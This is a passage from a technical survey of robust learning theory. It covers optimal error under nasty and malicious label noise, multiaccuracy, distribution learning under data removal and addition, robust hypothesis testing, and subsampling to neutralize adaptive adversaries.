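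Blanc's fixed-distribution learner achieves an error of η + ε for any class with finite VC dimension. It uses the share of the sample that an adversary must have corrupted if a candidate c were the target, and looks for a randomized hypothesis that satisfies, for every c,

(error of the hypothesis measured against c) ≤ (share the adversary must have corrupted if c is the target) + ε/2.

For the true target, the share on the right-hand side is at most about η, which gives the error bound. The hard part is showing that such a hypothesis exists. If the learner counted only the labels that c gets wrong, the right-hand side would be too small, because this count ignores D. If it looked only for instances too common or too rare, the result would not depend on c. Blanc combines the two into one measure and again uses the minimax theorem to show that this measure is large enough. In general, no learner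 can achieve error below η, a limit that Bshouty and colleagues had already proved for randomized hypotheses.

If the learner uses trustworthy unlabelled instances instead of a description of D, it needs Õ(d/ε⁴) of them, more than the number of labelled examples. Semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, usually uses unlabelled data because it is cheaper. Here, unlabelled data lowers the best possible error from 3η/2 to η, provided that the adversary could not tamper with it.

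The proof of this gain shows that a suitable hypothesis exists but gives no efficient way to find it, even with an ERM oracle. Blanc leaves finding an efficient algorithm as an open problem, and notes that plain ERM is not an obvious starting point because it does not use D.

### Why the hypothesis lies outside the class

ERM always outputs a member of the concept class, and this restriction does not raise the lowest error that a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee. For randomized hypotheses, Blanc shows that mixtures of members of the class cannot achieve any of the improved errors in the table.

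The class of functions that label exactly one of 50 instances positive has VC dimension 1. Suppose that η = 2%, each instance is equally common under D, and every label in the training set is negative. The adversary only had to relabel the positive instance, and nothing in the training set shows which one it was.

Every function in the class labels one instance positive. Any function other than the target is wrong about two instances, the one it labels positive and the one the target labels positive. Any mixture gives at least one of the 50 functions a weight of 2% or less. If that function is the target, the mixture has an error of at least 98% × 4% = 3.92%, close to the deterministic limit of 4%. The function that labels everything negative has an error of 2%, but it is not in the class. A majority vote of any three different members produces it, because no instance gets more than one positive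 vote.

The best hypothesis also depends on the type of corruption. Suppose that an instance makes up 3% of the training set and two thirds of its labels are positive. If the corruption could be malicious noise at a rate of 1%, the positive label may be correct, and the learner must predict positive with probability at least 3/4 to achieve the optimal guarantee. If the corruption could be label-only noise at a rate of 2%, the negative label may be correct, and the learner must predict positive with probability at most 2/3. No single algorithm can therefore achieve the optimal guarantee in both settings. The malicious-noise learner still beats ERM in both, since its guarantee of 3η/2 under nasty noise also covers changes to labels alone.

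### Making the hypothesis deterministic

A user may want a model that always gives the same answer for the same instance. The simplest way is to toss the coins once for each instance and keep the results. Whether this raises the error depends on how much mass any single instance has.

Suppose a hypothesis's predictions are chosen by coin toss on instances with a total mass of 2%, and the result of each toss is then fixed. If the mass is split equally among 1,000 instances, the fixed predictions will be wrong on about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16, so they will add close to 1% to the error. If a single instance has the whole 2%, its fixed prediction will add either nothing or 2%.

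If no instance has a probability above p_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ, fixing the tosses adds at most O(√(p_max · ln(1/δ))) to the error. The improved bounds therefore also hold for deterministic hypotheses when there are no heavy instances. Blanc's procedure generates the tosses from a short random seed, because storing one for every possible instance would be impractical.

Blanc suggests that a practical system could memorize the labels of heavy instances. This works when most of an instance's labels in the training set are correct, but not when correct and incorrect labels are tied or when the adversary has relabelled every copy of the instance.

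### The link to multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy, a condition from research on algorithmic fairness, requires a model's predictions to be unbiased on average over every set in a chosen family. For example, a model that predicts loan repayment might have to predict the right average repayment rate for each age group, though it could still be wrong about individuals.

In the notation above, h̄ is multiaccurate with tolerance τ for a class C if, for every c in C, the average of c(x)(y − h̄(x)) is at most τ. To cover a particular group, C has to include the function that is 1 on the group and 0 elsewhere, together with its negative. For a group of mass p, the condition then becomes

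|average prediction in the group − average label in the group| ≤ τ/p.

Blanc proves that for a class of functions with labels +1 and −1, multiaccuracy is equivalent to optimal learning under agnostic noise. The probability that the randomized hypothesis disagrees with c is half of 1 minus the average of c(x)h̄(x), and the probability that the label y disagrees with c is half of 1 minus the average of c(x)y. Subtracting the second from the first gives half the average of c(x)(y − h̄(x)). So h̄ is multiaccurate with tolerance 2ε exactly when, for every c, the hypothesis's error against c is at most ε plus the share of labels that disagree with c. If c is the target, that share is the agnostic corruption rate.

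The learners for malicious and nasty noise correspond to a stronger condition that adds calibration. A hypothesis is calibrated if, among instances that receive the same prediction, the average label equals that prediction. Applying a suitable g to a calibrated, multiaccurate hypothesis produces a hypothesis that meets the malicious-noise condition, but this takes more data and oracle calls than Blanc's direct search.

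Multiaccuracy originated in work on fairness, but it protects small groups less than large ones. The tolerance τ/p grows as the group shrinks. When τ and p are both 1%, the tolerance is 1, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. Blanc notes that some weakening of this kind is necessary because small sets contain few examples. Multiaccuracy is also defined using the training distribution's labels, even if they are corrupted, so if an adversary has relabelled a whole group, a multiaccurate model will match the false labels.

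### What an average bound means for a small group

All the guarantees in this section bound only the average error, by a multiple cη of the corruption rate η. A hypothesis can meet such a bound and still be wrong about every member of a group of mass p ≤ cη. The next table gives the resulting bound on the error within a group, cη/p, at η = 2%, ignoring the excess error ε.

| Group mass | Nasty noise, ERM (4%) | Nasty noise, randomized, distribution-independent (3%) | Nasty noise, randomized, fixed distribution (2%) | Malicious noise, randomized (1.02%) |
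|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 2% | No limit | No limit | No limit | 51% |
| 3% | No limit | No limit | 67% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Randomized hypotheses therefore extend protection to somewhat smaller groups, but give none to a group with mass 1%. The learner with the linear loss actually mislabels such a group if a nasty adversary silently relabels it. The function that labels the group negative then fits every training example, so the learner's hypothesis is allowed no expected mistakes on the training set beyond the slack ε. It must therefore label the whole group negative, which gives it an average error of 1%, well within the guaranteed 3%.

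Under malicious noise, the group has 980 genuine examples labeled positive and 2,000 fake ones labeled negative. The negative function fails to fit 980 examples, so the hypothesis may make at most 490 expected mistakes on the examples that this function fits. It can therefore label the group positive with probability at most 490/2,000, or 24.5%, so it is wrong about members of the group at least 75.5% of the time.

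## Removing data compared with adding data

In classification, an adversary with corruption rate η can raise the error by only a small multiple of η if the learner has enough data and computing time. Estimating the distribution that produced the data can be far more fragile. An adversary who removes 0.1% of that distribution can make a solvable estimation problem unsolvable, even for a learner with unlimited computing time. An adversary who adds data cannot do this without seeing the sample first.

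### Learning a distribution

In distribution learning, the examples have no labels. A learner receives n independent draws from an unknown distribution P and outputs an estimate of P. P belongs to a known class, such as all normal distributions. The error is the total variation distance between the estimate and P. A class is learnable if, for every ε, δ > 0, there is a sample size at which some learner has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every P in the class.

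A learnable class is robustly learnable if, for some constant α, a learner can guarantee an error of αη + ε at every corruption rate η. The constant may be large, but it cannot depend on η. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) proved that every learnable class is robustly learnable if an oblivious adversary only adds data, but that some are not if it removes data.

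### A point that identifies the distribution

The construction starts from a class of distributions that no learner can learn. Each distribution has its own finite set A of whole numbers. A draw produces a symbol shared by all the distributions 90% of the time, and a number chosen uniformly from A the other 10%. The learner knows everything except A.

Suppose the learner receives 100,000 draws, of which about 10,000 are numbers. A might contain 10¹⁵ numbers, or it might be a random subset of these with only 10¹² members. In both cases the 10,000 numbers are almost certainly all different, so the learner cannot distinguish the two cases. Yet the two distributions are almost 10% apart, because the distribution on the larger set puts hardly any probability on the smaller one. Any estimate is therefore at least about 5% away from one of them. More data does not make the class learnable, because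 A can be any finite set, and for every sample size some sets are too large.

Now give each distribution one extra point that encodes its identity. A draw then produces:

- the common symbol, with probability 1 − 1/j;
- a number chosen uniformly from A, with probability 1/j − 1/g(j);
- the identifying point, with probability 1/g(j).

Here j is a whole number that can differ between distributions, and g is a fixed function that grows faster than linearly. The identifying point encodes both A and j. With g(j) = j³ and j = 10, the three probabilities are 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%.

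This class is easy to learn. If the identifying point appears in the sample, the learner outputs the distribution that it names, with no error at all. Otherwise, the learner outputs the distribution that always produces the common symbol. That answer is wrong by 1/j, which is acceptable if 1/j is at most ε. If 1/j is larger than ε, the identifying point has a probability of at least 1/g(1/ε), so the learner misses it in n draws with probability at most

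(1 − 1/g(1/ε))ⁿ ≤ exp(−n/g(1/ε)).

A sample of g(1/ε) · ln(1/δ) draws is therefore enough. For ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this is about 37,000 draws. Since g can be any function that grows faster than linearly, the required sample size can be almost proportional to 1/ε.

### Erasing the identifying point

An oblivious subtractive adversary can remove the identifying point with a corruption rate of only 1/g(j). The learner then receives just common symbols and numbers from A, as in the original class, so the problem is again unlearnable.

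With j = 10, the adversary removes 0.1% of the distribution and forces an error of about 5%, which is 50 times η. With j = 100, it removes 0.0001% and forces an error of about 0.5%, or 5,000 times η. The ratio grows without limit as j increases, so no constant α can bound it. For any α, Ben-David and colleagues give a class of this kind, with g(j) = 32αj², on which no learner can guarantee an error of αη + ε at any corruption rate up to 1/(16α), even if it knows the rate.

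This is the clearest theorem about erasing a small part of the data. When an adversary erases a small group from a classification dataset, the learner may misclassify that group. Here, the erased point accounts for at most 0.1% of the error. The rest comes from the numbers in A, which the adversary left unchanged but which the learner could not interpret without the erased point.

Classification cannot collapse in this way. Blanc and colleagues note that, with unlimited computing time, finite VC dimension is enough to keep the error to order η under both malicious and nasty noise. The learner compares functions by their mistakes on the whole sample, so it does not depend on any small set of examples. But some classes of distributions are learnable only because of a few crucial examples. The construction builds on a 2023 result by Lechner and Ben-David that no measure like the VC dimension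 determines which classes of distributions are learnable.

### Why oblivious additions are harmless

Ben-David and colleagues show how to turn any learner for clean data into one that withstands Huber contamination, the oblivious form of addition:

1. Split the sample at random into two parts.
2. Run the clean-data learner on every subset of the first part, and keep each output as a candidate.
3. For each pair of candidates, find the set of outcomes to which the first candidate gives at least as much probability as the second. Statisticians call this a Yatracos set.
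4. Output the candidate whose probabilities for all these sets best match their frequencies in the second part.

One of the subsets in step 2 contains exactly the genuine examples. These were picked at random, so they are a fair sample from P, and the candidate learned from them is close to P. The contamination shifts each frequency in step 4 by at most about η, so this candidate matches the frequencies to within about η, and the chosen candidate matches them at least as well. The chosen candidate's probabilities for the Yatracos sets are therefore within about 2η of the true ones. Since the candidates differ most from each other on these sets, its total error is at most 2η + ε.

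The learner does not need to know η, because it tries subsets of every size, but it is too slow to be useful in practice. For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the proof uses more than 90,000 examples in the first part, so the number of subsets has more than 27,000 digits. Ben-David and colleagues did not look for an efficient algorithm, which they consider too much to hope for in such a general result.

Running a learner on every subset of the sample fails against removal because no subset contains the missing points. But if a class has a learner that withstands removal, the same method extends this to every oblivious change to the distribution, so removal is the only obstacle to robust learning in this setting. A general change removes some probability and adds some elsewhere, so one subset of the sample contains only the genuine examples that survived, and running the removal-proof learner on every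 subset produces a good candidate. If that learner guarantees an error of αη + ε under removal, the combined learner guarantees (2α + 4)η + ε under any oblivious change.

A class remains learnable under removal if, for every accuracy ε, there is a finite list of distributions that includes one within ε of each member of the class. The learner can then choose from the list by comparing Yatracos sets, with an error of at most 3η + ε. Every class that is learnable under pure differential privacy, which strictly limits how much one example can affect the output, meets this condition. Learnability under approximate differential privacy, which relaxes the limit slightly, does not guarantee learnability under removal. For example, a learner that uses noisy counts can learn the class with identifying points under approximate differential privacy, but that class becomes unlearnable under removal.

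### How an adaptive adversary replaces removal with addition

Ben-David and colleagues left open whether their result on additions also holds when the adversary sees the sample. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) used the same class to prove that it does not.

The first case is an adaptive adversary that removes data. It deletes as many identifying points as its budget allows and uses the rest to delete random examples. It does not need to know P, because identifying points are easy to recognize. As before, the learner then cannot tell a very large set from a random subset of it.

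They then invert this strategy. Take j = 10 and a sample of 100,000, which contains about 9,900 different numbers and 100 copies of an identifying point. There are again two possible worlds:

- In the first world, A is the set of 10¹⁵ numbers. The adversary looks at the 9,900 numbers in the sample, picks a random subset of A that has 10¹² members and includes all of them, and adds about 100 copies of that subset's identifying point.
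- In the second world, A is the smaller set. The adversary adds about 100 copies of the larger set's identifying point.

In both worlds, the learner gets the two identifying points about equally often, and every number in the sample belongs to both sets. The adversary has inserted the points that a subtractive adversary would have deleted from the other distribution's sample. The error is again at least about 5% in one of the worlds, although the adversary added only 0.1% to the data.

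An oblivious adversary cannot do this in the first world, because it would have to choose the smaller set before the draw. Almost none of the 9,900 numbers would then belong to that set, so the learner could dismiss the false identifying point.

This attack uses a different strategy in each world. Lechner and colleagues also construct a single strategy that defeats every learner, including one designed to resist it. The adversary adds two batches of identifying points instead of one, which doubles its budget, and chooses at random whether neither, one or both point to the larger set. Counting the genuine batch, the learner finds one, two or three batches for the larger set in the first world, and zero, one or two in the second. The learner can tell which world it is in only when the count is zero or three.

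The table, adapted from Lechner and colleagues, shows whether every class that is learnable from clean data is also robustly learnable.

| Adversary | Removes data | Adds data |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | No (Ben-David and colleagues) | Yes (Ben-David and colleagues) |
| Adaptive | No (follows from the oblivious case) | No (Lechner and colleagues) |

Blanc and Valiant proved a general equivalence between adaptive and oblivious adversaries, but the sample size in their result grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. That number is unlimited here, so the difference between the two types of addition does not contradict their result.

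### How much depends on the construction

Lechner and colleagues describe their problem as "somewhat contrived". Real data rarely contain a point that encodes the whole distribution, and the impossibility results need an infinite domain. If there are only N possible outcomes, a learner can ignore the class and record how often each outcome occurs. With on the order of N/ε² examples, this gives an error of at most about η + ε, even if an adversary removed a share η of the distribution.

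On a finite domain, erasing the identifying point increases the amount of data the learner needs. Suppose that A contains only numbers up to 4 million and that about 10% of draws produce one of them. If the identifying point has a probability of 0.1%, about 4,600 draws are enough to find it with probability 99%. If the point is erased, the learner needs at least a million draws to reach an error of 1.25% with probability 6/7, according to a lower bound that Ben-David and colleagues use in their proof.

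### Testing between two distributions

Removal has a milder effect when the learner only has to decide which of two known distributions, P or Q, produced the data. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) studied this problem on finite domains in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. They measured its difficulty by the number of examples needed for the probabilities of wrongly choosing P and wrongly choosing Q to add up to at most 10%.

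Oblivious removal can be described as selective censoring. Each outcome x reaches the statistician with probability a(x), and otherwise a blank takes its place. Once the blanks are dropped, the statistician has a smaller but otherwise ordinary dataset, whose examples are independent draws from the altered distribution. A survey works this way if people who would give one particular answer tend not to return the form.

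Their main example has three outcomes. With one choice of its parameter, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Under P | Under Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0% |

Outcome 3 is rare, but a single occurrence proves that the data came from P. On clean data, a statistician can wait for it, which takes about 1,150 examples. If an adversary removes half of these occurrences, the number of examples needed rises to about 2,300. If the adversary removes all of them, only the small differences between outcomes 1 and 2 remain, and the adversary can shrink these further by censoring outcome 1 under Q. The statistician then has to distinguish 49.1% from 49.9%, which takes about 42,000 examples.

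Erasing a rare outcome of mass p in this example raises the required sample size from order 1/p to order 1/p². Erasing the last few occurrences can cause most of the increase. As p shrinks, the sample sizes required at two corruption rates can differ by a power of 1/p even though the rates become almost equal. However, the increase is at most quadratic if η is at most a quarter of the distance between P and Q, so the problem remains solvable.

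Vallinayagam and colleagues also worked out the adversary's best strategy, which Huber had done for additions and TV noise in 1965. To disguise P, the adversary censors the outcomes that favour P most strongly, until the ratio of their probabilities under P and Q falls to a cap t. If H is the set of outcomes whose ratio exceeds t, the budget determines the cap through

P(H) − t · Q(H) = η.

The adversary disguises Q in the same way, by censoring outcomes that favour Q. If outcomes impossible under Q have a total probability above η under P, no finite cap satisfies the equation, and the adversary can make these outcomes rarer but cannot remove them entirely.

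In this problem, adding data is about as powerful as removing it, even when the adversary is oblivious. An adversary can neutralize outcome 3 by deleting it from P's data or by adding it to Q's data at the same frequency, and either requires a corruption rate of about 0.2%. With only two candidates, the adversary knows in advance which distribution to imitate, so it does not need to see the sample as it does in distribution learning. TV noise needs only half the rate, because it can lower the frequency of outcome 3 to 0.1% under P and raise it to 0.1% under Q. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that these comparisons hold for every pair of distributions on a finite domain, up to constant factors in the sample size and, where removal is involved, a small margin in η. Likewise, an adaptive adversary is no more powerful than an oblivious one with a slightly higher corruption rate.

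If a statistician underestimates the removal rate η, collecting more data may not help. Suppose they use the optimal test for a removal rate of 0.15%, but an adversary removes 0.2%. The test is designed for outcome 3 to still appear in about 0.05% of the data from P, so its absence counts as evidence for Q. If the data came from P and the adversary removed every occurrence of outcome 3, this evidence outweighs the evidence from outcomes 1 and 2, and the probability of wrongly choosing Q approaches 100% as the sample grows.

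## Seeing the sample compared with committing in advance

In distribution learning on an infinite domain, an adversary that adds data can do far more damage if it sees the sample first. When the number of possible examples is finite, this advantage is limited. Blanc and Valiant (2024, revised October 2026) proved that a learner can then cancel it by collecting more data and using only a random subset.

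### An algorithm that only an adaptive adversary can control

Suppose a sample consists of 100,000 fair coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, and an algorithm accepts the sample if the number of 1s is divisible by 100. On clean data it accepts about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary with η = 2% can change the coin's bias, but the number of 1s still has a standard deviation of about 158, so the algorithm still accepts about 1% of the time. An adaptive adversary can make the algorithm accept every time by counting the 1s and changing at most 50 tosses, or 0.05% of the sample, to reach a multiple of 100.

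Blanc and colleagues gave an example of this kind in 2022 to show that some algorithms need modification before they can withstand an adaptive adversary. Their proposed modification, the subsampling filter, works in three steps:

1. Collect m examples, where m is much larger than the number n that the algorithm needs.
2. Let the adversary corrupt this larger sample.
3. Pick n of the m examples at random and run the original algorithm on them.

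In the coin example, the adversary can still fix the number of 1s in the larger sample, but the number in the random subsample again varies by about 158, so the adversary cannot control whether it is divisible by 100. Blanc and colleagues conjectured that subsampling works for every standard type of corruption and every algorithm. The 2024 theorem confirmed the conjecture.

### One cost function for both adversaries

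To compare the two adversaries fairly, the changes they may make have to match. Blanc and Valiant describe each type of corruption by a cost function ρ, where ρ(x, y) is the price of changing an example x into y. Leaving an example alone costs nothing, and an infinite price forbids a change. The same function defines both adversaries:

- The adaptive adversary sees the sample x₁, …, xₙ and replaces it with any y₁, …, yₙ for which the average of ρ(xᵢ, yᵢ) is at most 1.
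- The oblivious adversary fixes a rule, before the draw, for changing each possible x into some y, perhaps at random. The average cost of this rule for x drawn from D must be at most 1. The learner's examples are independent draws from the resulting distribution D′.

For nasty noise, the cost function assigns a cost of 1/η to every change. With η = 2%, each change has a cost of 50, and the adversary can make up to 2,000 changes in a sample of 100,000. An oblivious adversary with the same cost function can change a draw from D with probability at most 2%, so it can produce any D′ within total variation distance 2% of D, which is TV noise.

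Other types of corruption have other prices:

| Type of corruption | Permitted changes | Price of a change | Degree d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty noise and TV noise | Any example into any other | 1/η | Number of possible examples |
| Nasty classification noise and agnostic noise | The label only | 1/η | Number of possible labels |
| Removal | Any example into a blank | 1/η | 2 |
| Addition | A blank into any example | 0 | Number of possible examples, plus 1 |

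For removal, the learner ignores the blanks. For addition, each position starts blank with probability η, and the adversary may fill the blanks but change nothing else.

The degree d is the largest number of forms that the adversary can give a single example, including its original form. It is unrelated to the VC dimension. Under removal, an example can only stay or disappear, so d = 2. Flipping binary labels also gives d = 2.

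### The theorem and its price

Take any algorithm A that uses n examples, and let A′ be the same algorithm run on a random subsample of m examples. The theorem applies if m is of order

n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴.

For any yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether the learned hypothesis's error exceeds 5%, the adaptive adversary's best chance of making the output of A′ pass is within ε of the oblivious adversary's best chance of making the output of A pass. For example, if TV noise can push A's error above 5% with probability at most 1%, nasty noise at the same rate can push the error of A′ above 5% with probability at most 1% + ε.

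The corruption rate is the same on both sides and does not appear in the formula for m. The learner does not have to know how A works, and A′ is efficient whenever A is.

The amount of data is another matter. With n = 100, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives

10⁸ × 0.48 / 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

examples, constants aside. Under nasty noise the number grows with the size of the domain, though only through its logarithm. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe an example, ln d is about 693, and the same n and ε require about 5 × 10¹⁷ examples. The theorem therefore settles a question about what is possible in principle, and at these sizes it is no practical recipe.

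The increase may not have to be this large. Blanc and Valiant prove that some tasks need an increase from n to about n², which is well below n⁴. For subsampling, m must depend to some extent on |X|, the number of possible examples. Blanc and colleagues had already shown that, for additions, subsampling can fail if m is below about n · log|X|/(log n)².

Their counterexample is an algorithm that checks whether every point in the sample resembles another one. The points are long strings of random bits, so genuine points almost never resemble each other or anything an adversary prepared in advance. An adversary who sees the sample can add points that match the genuine ones, so even a random subsample almost always passes the check.

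A different general method would not do much better than subsampling. Blanc and colleagues proved that if any algorithm using m examples removes the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the sample, then subsampling from about m² examples does too.

### Why the subsample neutralizes the adversary

Blanc and Valiant show that, even for coin tosses, some adaptive strategies produce subsamples that no single oblivious strategy can reproduce, so the theorem cannot be proved by matching each adaptive strategy with one oblivious strategy. In their example, η = 1/2, the coin is fair and the subsample has two tosses. The adaptive adversary sees which side came up less often and flips all of those tosses, so the whole sample is either all 0s or all 1s. The subsample is then 00 or 11, each half the time. Independent draws from a single distribution cannot produce this, because any coin that can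 give both 00 and 11 will also sometimes give 01.

But an oblivious adversary could first toss its own coin, then commit to either the distribution that always gives 0 or the one that always gives 1. Both are within distance 1/2 of the fair coin. This randomized strategy reproduces the subsamples exactly. It also suffices for the theorem, because if a mixture of oblivious strategies makes the learner fail with a certain probability, at least one strategy in the mixture makes it fail at least that often.

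The proof extends this idea to every adaptive strategy:

1. Reveal k random examples from the corrupted sample. In the coin example, one toss is enough to show whether the rest are 0s or 1s.
2. Show that, for a suitable k, another n examples chosen at random are now almost independent of one another. As long as they remain strongly dependent, revealing more examples gives information about the others. The adversary can give each example only d forms, which limits how much dependence it can create, so this dependence eventually runs out. To bring the remaining dependence down to ε, k must be of order n² ln d/ε².
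3. Show that an oblivious adversary could have chosen the distribution of these examples. The k revealed examples carry at most k ln d units of information about the clean versions of the others. Spread over m examples, this is too little to make the clean data look much different from draws from D. For n draws to stay within ε, m must be of order n²k ln d/ε².

Substituting the k from the second step into the third gives n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴. With n = 100, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, k is about 700,000. These examples exist only in the proof, and the learner never reveals them.

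Conversely, the adaptive adversary must be at least as strong as the oblivious one, because it can imitate an oblivious strategy by applying the same rule to each example it sees. In some samples this exceeds its budget, so it has to leave some examples unchanged. This affects at most 5√m examples on average, and a random subsample is unlikely to contain any of them if m is at least 25n²/ε².

### Results before the general theorem

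Blanc and colleagues had already proved the conjecture for additive noise and for algorithms that use only averages.

The proof for additions relies on the list of possible additions being the same whatever the sample contains. For any one set of added points, the genuine sample is extremely unlikely to make that set much more damaging than an oblivious adversary's additions. There are too many possible sets to rule out one by one. However, a small subsample drawn from a large set of different points is indistinguishable from one drawn from many copies of about n²/ε of those points, so the proof has to consider far fewer sets.

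This argument does not carry over to removal. An adversary who must choose in advance to remove the 17th, 40th and 58th examples does not know what it is removing. The effect of each choice depends on the genuine data, so the proof cannot reduce the choices to a short list fixed before the draw. The general theorem therefore needed a different proof.

The result for additions also covers malicious noise, which after subsampling is equivalent to both Huber contamination and its adaptive version. Blanc and colleagues applied the result to a method for selecting relevant features. Deng and others had shown in 2021 that this method works under oblivious additions but fails under adaptive ones. With subsampling, it works under both.

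The other case concerns statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm queries only averages, such as the share of examples with a positive label, rather than individual examples, and receives each answer to within a tolerance τ. To run the algorithm on real data, a program computes each average on the sample and rounds it to the nearest multiple of τ.

These algorithms need no subsampling. For q queries and a failure probability δ, a sample of order

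(q ln(1/τ) + ln(1/δ))/τ²

is enough for all the answers to match, within τ, a distribution that the oblivious adversary could have chosen. Under removal there is an extra factor of 1/(1 − η)². For 100 queries with τ = δ = 1%, this comes to about 4.7 million examples, constants aside.

The reason is easiest to see for a single query. Changing one genuine example barely changes the highest average that an adaptive adversary can produce from a sample, so this maximum is nearly the same for almost every sample. An oblivious adversary can match the typical maximum by committing to the mixture of all the corrupted samples that the adaptive one would have produced. A separate geometric argument reduces several queries to one.

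Blanc and colleagues noted that all the algorithms they knew to be robust to adversarial noise fit this form. Blanc and Valiant point out that finding a version of an algorithm that uses only averages can be difficult, and that the original sample size does not determine the number of queries or the tolerance this version needs. Subsampling, by contrast, works with the original algorithm unchanged.

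### Hiding repeated values

Seeing the sample matters most when the evidence consists of a few coincidences. Suppose a learner estimates how many equally likely values an unknown set contains by drawing from it and counting repeats. Among 5,000 draws there are about 12.5 million pairs, so the learner should see about 12 repeats if the set has a million values, and probably none if it has 100 million.

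An adaptive adversary who can only remove data deletes the second copy of each repeated value, which takes about 12 deletions, or 0.25% of the sample. The remaining draws, just under 5,000, are all different, as they would be if there were 100 million values.

No estimator can recover the size of the set. Suppose the set was chosen at random from a much larger domain. Once the adversary deletes the repeats, the sample is a random collection of different members of that domain, whatever the set's size. The adversary can also delete a few more draws to bring the total to a fixed number, so that the number of missing draws does not reveal the set's size.

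An oblivious adversary cannot delete second copies, because it does not know which values will repeat. It can only make certain values rarer or rule them out. If it rules out half of the million values, the learner's 5,000 draws come from the other 500,000, and the expected number of repeats rises to 25. Repeats are least frequent when all values are equally likely, so no oblivious removal can bring the expected number below the original 12.

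With more data, the adaptive adversary eventually runs out of deletions. A sample of s draws from K values has about s²/(2K) repeats, while the adversary can delete ηs draws. It can therefore hide all the repeats as long as

s ≤ 2ηK.

For a million values and η = 2%, this is 40,000 draws, whereas a few thousand would be enough against an oblivious adversary. Blanc and Valiant prove the general result for an adversary who can remove half the data. If there are at most K values, about √K draws are enough under oblivious removal, but about K are needed under adaptive removal, an increase from n to n², up to logarithmic factors. Their printed proof has two slips that do not affect the result. It has the test accept a large set when it finds a repeat, but the test should do so when it finds none. One bound on the number of repeats is also too small by a factor of 2.

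Subsampling solves the problem here with far fewer draws than the theorem's general formula requires. If the learner collects 10 million draws from a million values, each value appears about ten times. An adversary who can delete 200,000 draws does the most damage by deleting copies of the most frequent values. In a random subsample of 5,000, this lowers the expected number of repeats only from 12.5 to about 12.2. For n = 5,000, d = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula would require about 3 × 10¹⁸ draws.

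### Aligning false points with the genuine ones

An adversary that can only add data can also gain from seeing the sample. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) studied a basic signal detection problem in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*. Each example is a list of r measurements with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1. The learner must decide whether the mean is zero in every dimension or is at least a distance α from zero, in an unknown direction.

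On clean data, the learner can add up all the examples and check whether the sum is unusually long. This takes about √r/α² examples. Estimating the mean itself takes about r/α². The numbers needed under corruption are, up to logarithmic factors and for η somewhat smaller than α:

| Adversary | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| None | √r/α² |
| Oblivious | The largest of √r/α², rη³/α⁴ and the smaller of r^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and rη/α² |
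| Adaptive | The larger of √r/α² and rη²/α⁴ |

The difference is large when α and η are both close to 1/√r, which is 1% for r = 10,000. In that case, clean data requires about a million examples. The oblivious adversary doesn't increase this number, but the adaptive one raises it to about 100 million, as many as it takes to estimate the mean. For general r, with α and η still close to 1/√r, the adaptive adversary raises the requirement from n to n^(4/3).

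An adaptive adversary has an advantage because it knows the direction of the sum of the genuine examples. Even if the true mean is zero, the noise in these examples does not cancel exactly, so their sum points in some random direction. An oblivious adversary must choose its false points before this direction exists. In r = 10,000 dimensions, the sum of its points is almost perpendicular to the genuine sum, with a typical correlation of about 1/√r, or 0.01. An adaptive adversary sees the genuine sum and can tilt each false point slightly towards or away from it. Together, these tilts lengthen or shorten the total sum without making any single point look unusual.

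In Canonne and colleagues' model, the oblivious adversary replaces examples without knowing what they contain, which amounts to adding data. The adaptive adversary can also choose which genuine examples to remove. To check that this ability to remove examples did not cause the gap between the two adversaries, they proved that the gap remains when the adaptive adversary may only add points.

The learner can lose the benefit of an oblivious adversary by cleaning its data. If it uses the common method of examining the whole sample and deleting suspicious points, the genuine points that remain depend on the false ones, much as if the adversary had seen the sample. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample at random into two parts. They use one part to find suspicious directions, and delete points from the other only if they lie unusually far along those directions.

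Their test takes exponential time, and the gap may disappear for practical algorithms. Canonne and colleagues give a fast algorithm that withstands the adaptive adversary using the number of examples listed in the table. They also prove that low-degree algorithms, a broad class of efficient methods, need just as many even under Huber contamination. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that no efficient algorithm can manage with fewer examples when the adversary hasn't seen the sample. For estimating a mean, the number of examples needed is of the same order under both adversaries, even with unlimited computing time.

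Vallinayagam and colleagues found that there is no such gap when the learner has to choose between two known distributions on a finite domain. A test for that problem can give each outcome a score in advance and add up the scores, so the effect of one corruption on the total does not depend on the rest of the sample.

### Subsampling does not restore an erased group

Once a group is erased from the dataset, it is absent from every subsample. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the adaptive adversary does no better than the oblivious one. Under TV noise, the oblivious adversary can erase the group too.

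Subsampling can remove the extra help that the adversary gets from chance. If a learner uses 1,000 examples and η = 1%, a nasty adversary can replace ten of them. A group with mass 1.2% has 12 members in the sample on average, more than the adversary can replace. But in about 35% of samples it has ten or fewer, and an adversary who sees the sample can then erase it. An oblivious adversary can lower the group's mass only to 0.2%, in which case about 14% of samples contain no member of the group.

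If the learner instead draws its 1,000 examples from a corrupted set of a million, chance no longer helps the adversary in this way. The larger set has about 12,000 members of the group, and the adversary can replace 10,000 of them. That leaves about 2,000, or 0.2% of the set, the same share that the oblivious adversary would leave.

| Group mass | Adaptive adversary, sample of 1,000 | Adaptive adversary, 1,000 picked from 1,000,000 | Oblivious adversary, sample of 1,000 |
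|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2% | 35% | 14% | 14% |

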